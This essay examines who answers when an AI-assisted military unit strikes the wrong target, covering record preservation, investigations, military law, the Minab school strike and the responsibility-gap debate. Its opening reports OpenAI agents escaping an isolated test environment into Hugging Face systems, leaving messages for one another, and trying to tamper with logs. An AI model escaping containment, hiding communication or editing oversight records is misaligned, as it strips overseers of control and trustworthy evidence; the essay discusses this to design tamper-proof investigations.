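Before the brigade goes back to the old software, its warrant officer has to copy everything the new version left behind. A case from July 2026 shows why the order matters. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team had repaired an internal service a few days before the intrusion, which also erased messages the agents had been leaving for one another. Another team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the repair had not learned of its significance.

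OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The Army should do the same with the vision software by keeping an exact copy that only investigators may run. The other records it needs are less obvious:

| Record | What it could show about the strike |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the vision software and planning agent | Whether the same video produces the same mistake again |
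| The night's order and the agent's standing instructions | Whether the order allowed the attack |
| Raw video from every drone | What a careful person could have seen |
| A recording of the supervisor's screen, with times | What she did see, and for how long |
| The agent's taskings, tool use and written reasoning | Why it reported the vehicle |
| Every human approval, rejection and halt | Whether she normally checked or approved everything |
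| Test results, release notice and training data | Who knew of a weakness before the strike |

According to Nichols, accountability requires both a commander and an auditable record. The records he would require from his pilot units include most of those in this table, but not the screen recording or the test results. Without those two, investigators would tend to blame the people inside the unit because they would have no evidence about the people outside it.

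The agent should not be able to edit any of these records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. Investigators should also be careful with an agent's written reasoning, which is useful evidence but may leave out what drove the agent's behavior.

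Testers can then run the recorded video through the quarantined software and change one thing at a time. They might remove the trailer's cover from the image, or run the same video through the previous version. If only the new version detects an armored vehicle, the update is the most likely cause. The test is less conclusive for the planning agent, which may respond differently when given the same situation twice.

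Finding out why the update caused the mistake requires more access. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They could learn more by removing part of the training data and seeing how the model's behavior changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

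The Army could run its own copy of the vision software, but a supplier may hold the training data. The supplier clause in NSPM-11 does not mention investigators, so the contract has to guarantee in advance that they can access that data if something goes wrong.

An independent investigation is expensive, but some independence is better than none. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published a statement about what the company had redacted. To investigate the strike at the ford, the Army could appoint an officer from outside the division and a technical expert who doesn't work for the supplier.

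The US military often runs two inquiries after a serious accident. A safety investigation looks for the cause and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A command investigation gathers evidence that can support discipline. The supervisor is more likely to admit to the safety investigators that she barely looked at the picture. Both inquiries need the same machine records, so the warrant officer should make two sets of copies.

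### Reporting and returning to service

The department's law-of-war directive, 2311.01, requires commanders to report credible information about a possible violation up the chain of command without waiting for proof. The brigade's first report should go out within hours and give the place, the time, the casualties, the software versions and what the brigade has stopped. It should leave the cause open, because an early guess of "operator error" is hard to retract.

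In NSPM-11, the White House defines AI incident response as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and enemy attacks. An office that read this narrowly might not count the strike as an incident, because the software may have performed exactly as it did in testing, where it also mistook some trailers for armor. It would be safer to require a report whenever an AI unit harms the wrong people, even if nothing malfunctioned.

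Before the armed drones return to service, someone has to fix the fault and show that the fix works. If engineers retrain the software, the usual 59 error-free trials would be too few for a weapon, because the software could still mistake one farm vehicle in 20 for armor. At least 299 would be safer.

Even after the certifying official releases the new version, the brigade commander might require a second drone to view each target from another angle. If nobody finds the cause, the unit should go back to carrying only cameras.

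### Who can answer in US law

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, prosecutors would have a clear case if the brigade commander ordered the unit to destroy every vehicle at the ford, civilian or not. Article 77 covers anyone who "causes an act to be done" that would be an offense if he did it himself, so he would be liable even if software did the killing. A supervisor who knowingly selected the tractor could be guilty too, because following orders is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would know the order was unlawful. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse such an order, but the planning agent might not refuse it, so the supervisors are the last reliable check.

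Dereliction of duty, under Article 92, is the more likely charge after a mistake. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it willfully or through neglect or "culpable inefficiency". Suppose the certificate allowed attacks only after a second drone confirmed the target, and the commander told his supervisors to skip this step because it was slow. He neglected a duty even though he never wanted to hurt a civilian. If he had followed every procedure and the picture had fooled a careful supervisor, neither of them would be derelict. The law of war also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

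Command responsibility is the doctrine that a commander can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Its best-known American case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines. A US military commission sentenced him to death, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1946. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- the accused had effective command over the subordinates
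- the subordinates committed crimes or were about to
- the accused knew or should have known
- the accused failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish them.

The Uniform Code has no separate offense of this kind, and American courts have been less willing to convict when the accused was American. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the panel that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known what his men were doing, and the panel acquitted him.

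The doctrine fits an AI unit badly because it applies only when someone else has committed a crime. Killing the farmers would be murder only if whoever did it had a guilty state of mind, and in law software has none. If no human in the unit committed a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent and has nobody to punish. He could have the model retrained, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment. The doctrine would still apply if the supervisor had chosen the tractor on purpose and the commander had ignored an earlier case. It wouldn't make him liable for what the engineers did, because they are not his subordinates.

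Lawmakers could extend the doctrine to machines by asking whether the act would have been a crime if a human had done it. But they would then have to assume what that human intended. Assuming that he meant to kill farmers would make the commander a war criminal for every software error, while assuming an honest mistake would again mean there was no crime.

Superiors can relieve a commander who has committed no crime if they lose confidence in him, which requires much less proof than a conviction. The Navy relieved the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain on this ground after the ship collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. He later pleaded guilty to dereliction. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Navy had trained the crew too little and that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering controls had made errors more likely. The captain answered for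 a crew that didn't understand the controls, although he had designed neither the controls nor the Navy's training system.

The United States can be responsible even if no individual is. Under international law, a state owes reparation for violations by its armed forces, whether a soldier or a drone delivered the weapon. Enforcing this is difficult because foreign courts usually can't hear claims against the United States over its military operations, and American law bars most claims that arise from combat. The Army could still pay the farmers' families without admitting fault, as it has paid other families.

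### What the Minab inquiry has established

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, put a general from outside the command in charge of a formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

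The Pentagon does not appear to have published the result of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections, while an official said the inquiry was still going on. Without a public finding about AI, nobody can yet cite the inquiry as proof that AI caused the strike.

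The evidence for outdated intelligence is stronger. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes a preliminary review that found Central Command had created the target's coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school and a neighboring naval base had once been a single compound.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, gives much more detail from unnamed officials, who described many small failures. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one,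 and nobody on that team reviewed the school. Some staff relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven system and expected it to flag outdated information.

In this account, the site was misclassified before anyone entered it into Maven, and the target still went through the usual stages of review. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Later articles, including the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, present over-reliance on AI as a Pentagon finding, but they rely on the same Bloomberg reporting and so do not independently confirm it.

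If the officials are right, nobody in the Minab case had a duty to check for old data. Staff expected Maven to catch old data, Palantir did not think that was its job, and the civilian-harm review was customary but not mandatory. A prosecutor would struggle to prove dereliction, because each person could point out that the missing check was not their duty. An order for an AI unit should therefore name the person who checks the age of each important fact.

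A United Nations fact-finding mission examined the state's responsibility for the strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. In November, an Iranian vice president said that Tehran was pursuing legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

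The House's draft defense bill would make the Pentagon give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon can postpone that deadline by not finishing the report, which officials say has been all but complete for months. For an AI unit, it would be better to set the deadline from the day of the strike and require interim reports, especially since other brigades may be flying the same software.

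### The responsibility-gap argument

Minab involved people who could have been given clearer duties. A more radical argument holds that with autonomous machines, there may be nobody who could fairly answer even if everyone's duties were clear. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Combined, their argument runs roughly as follows:

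1. A military should not kill people by means for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.
2. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
3. A machine that learns and chooses for itself can act in ways that neither its makers nor its commander could foresee or control.
4. The machine can't be responsible in their place, because it can't suffer punishment.
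5. So for some killings by such machines, nobody can fairly be held responsible.
6. So militaries should not use them.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control fully but are not fit to bear the blame themselves.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning while they work, but the invented unit's models stay fixed during missions. A human also selects every target. Nobody could foresee that the software would misidentify this particular trailer, but testers could measure how often it misidentifies trailers. Drivers, surgeons and artillery officers answer for risks they know only in this general way. This objection weakens as units gain autonomy. A planning agent that creates other agents and picks its own targets for a week would be much closer to what Matthias and Sparrow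 feared.

The second premise can be challenged by comparing AI units to explosives. Someone who uses explosives near a road may have to pay for the damage even if she was careful, because she chose to create the danger. On the same reasoning, whoever decides to field an AI unit should be liable for its mistakes. One advantage of this approach is that it focuses scrutiny on the decision to field the unit, which people had time to think about. But this kind of liability would compensate the farmers' families without showing that anyone had done wrong, so Sparrow could reply that there is still no one to blame.

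James Kraska, a law professor at the Naval War College, argued in 2021 that military law already fills the gap because commanders are accountable for all the forces and weapons under their command. In his view, this accountability is broader than criminal command responsibility, so a commander answers directly for using an agent even though the agent can't commit a crime. Kraska is right about how armed forces work, as the case of the McCain's captain shows. His answer is less satisfying if the worry is about fairness, because a rule that always holds someone accountable can make that person a scapegoat.

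The White House declares in NSPM-11 that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but the sentence refers to "these obligations", meaning the memorandum's rules on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not settle who answers for other failures, such as a tractor in a foreign river. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) ties accountability to the same list, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the sentence as being about privacy and civil liberties.

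The April targeting doctrine is more relevant because it covers the law of war. According to NDTV, it also makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, regardless of any automated tool involved. The Pentagon will therefore hold the commander accountable, but whether that is fair depends on what the commander could have known and done.

### A model that others changed

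Fairness is hardest to judge when someone else has altered the unit. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, says that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. Holding the brigade commander accountable for the new vision software is hard to defend if he had no authority over it. To be held accountable fairly, he should have known that the software had changed, seen test results for his own missions, and been free to refuse the new version or limit its use.

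Nichols wants commanders to take responsibility for every risk their agents create, but he also wants units to control the model weights. Holding commanders responsible for every risk is much fairer when their units have that control. The hypothetical brigade can't retrain its model but can decide when to install a new version, so its commander should answer for that decision and for how he used the AI unit afterwards.

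| What the investigators find | Who should mainly answer | The brigade commander's share |
|---|---|---|
| The release notice warned about covered trailers, and he didn't tell the supervisors | Brigade commander | Most of it |
| Testers saw the weakness but left it out of the notice | Testers and certifying official | Any warning signs he ignored |
| The portfolio manager's office installed the version without his consent | Whoever ordered the installation | Failing to halt the unit if he noticed a change |
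| The supplier hid a failed test | The company and the people who hid it | None, unless he had other warnings |
| The supervisor approved a clear picture of a tractor without looking | Supervisor | Overlooking the habit if her log showed it |
| No reasonable test would have found the flaw | No individual; the United States compensates the families | None |

The supplier may be the hardest of these parties to hold accountable. Its engineers at home are civilians who are not subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A company would therefore lose this protection if it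 hid a failed test, but disclosing the test would shift much of the responsibility to the Army.

In the last row, no one is to blame. Armies already accept that a helicopter can crash because of a flaw nobody could have found. With AI units, officials may put every failure in this row, because someone can always claim that a model's behavior was unforeseeable. The Army can limit this by writing down, before it fields a unit, which tests it considers reasonable, so that anyone who skips one can be held accountable.

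Suppose the investigators find that the software mistook covered trailers for armor in four of 40 trials, and that the release notice gave the brigade only one overall accuracy score. The certifying official is the first to answer for the failure, because she left out the error that the brigade most needed to know about. She could face a charge of dereliction if she had a clear duty to report results by task. The supervisor saw a blurred shape for 12 seconds, with a label that testers had told her to believe, and probably did nothing wrong. The brigade commander should have asked for the test records when he saw a single score, but he installed the version without them. For that, a reprimand seems fairer than a court-martial.
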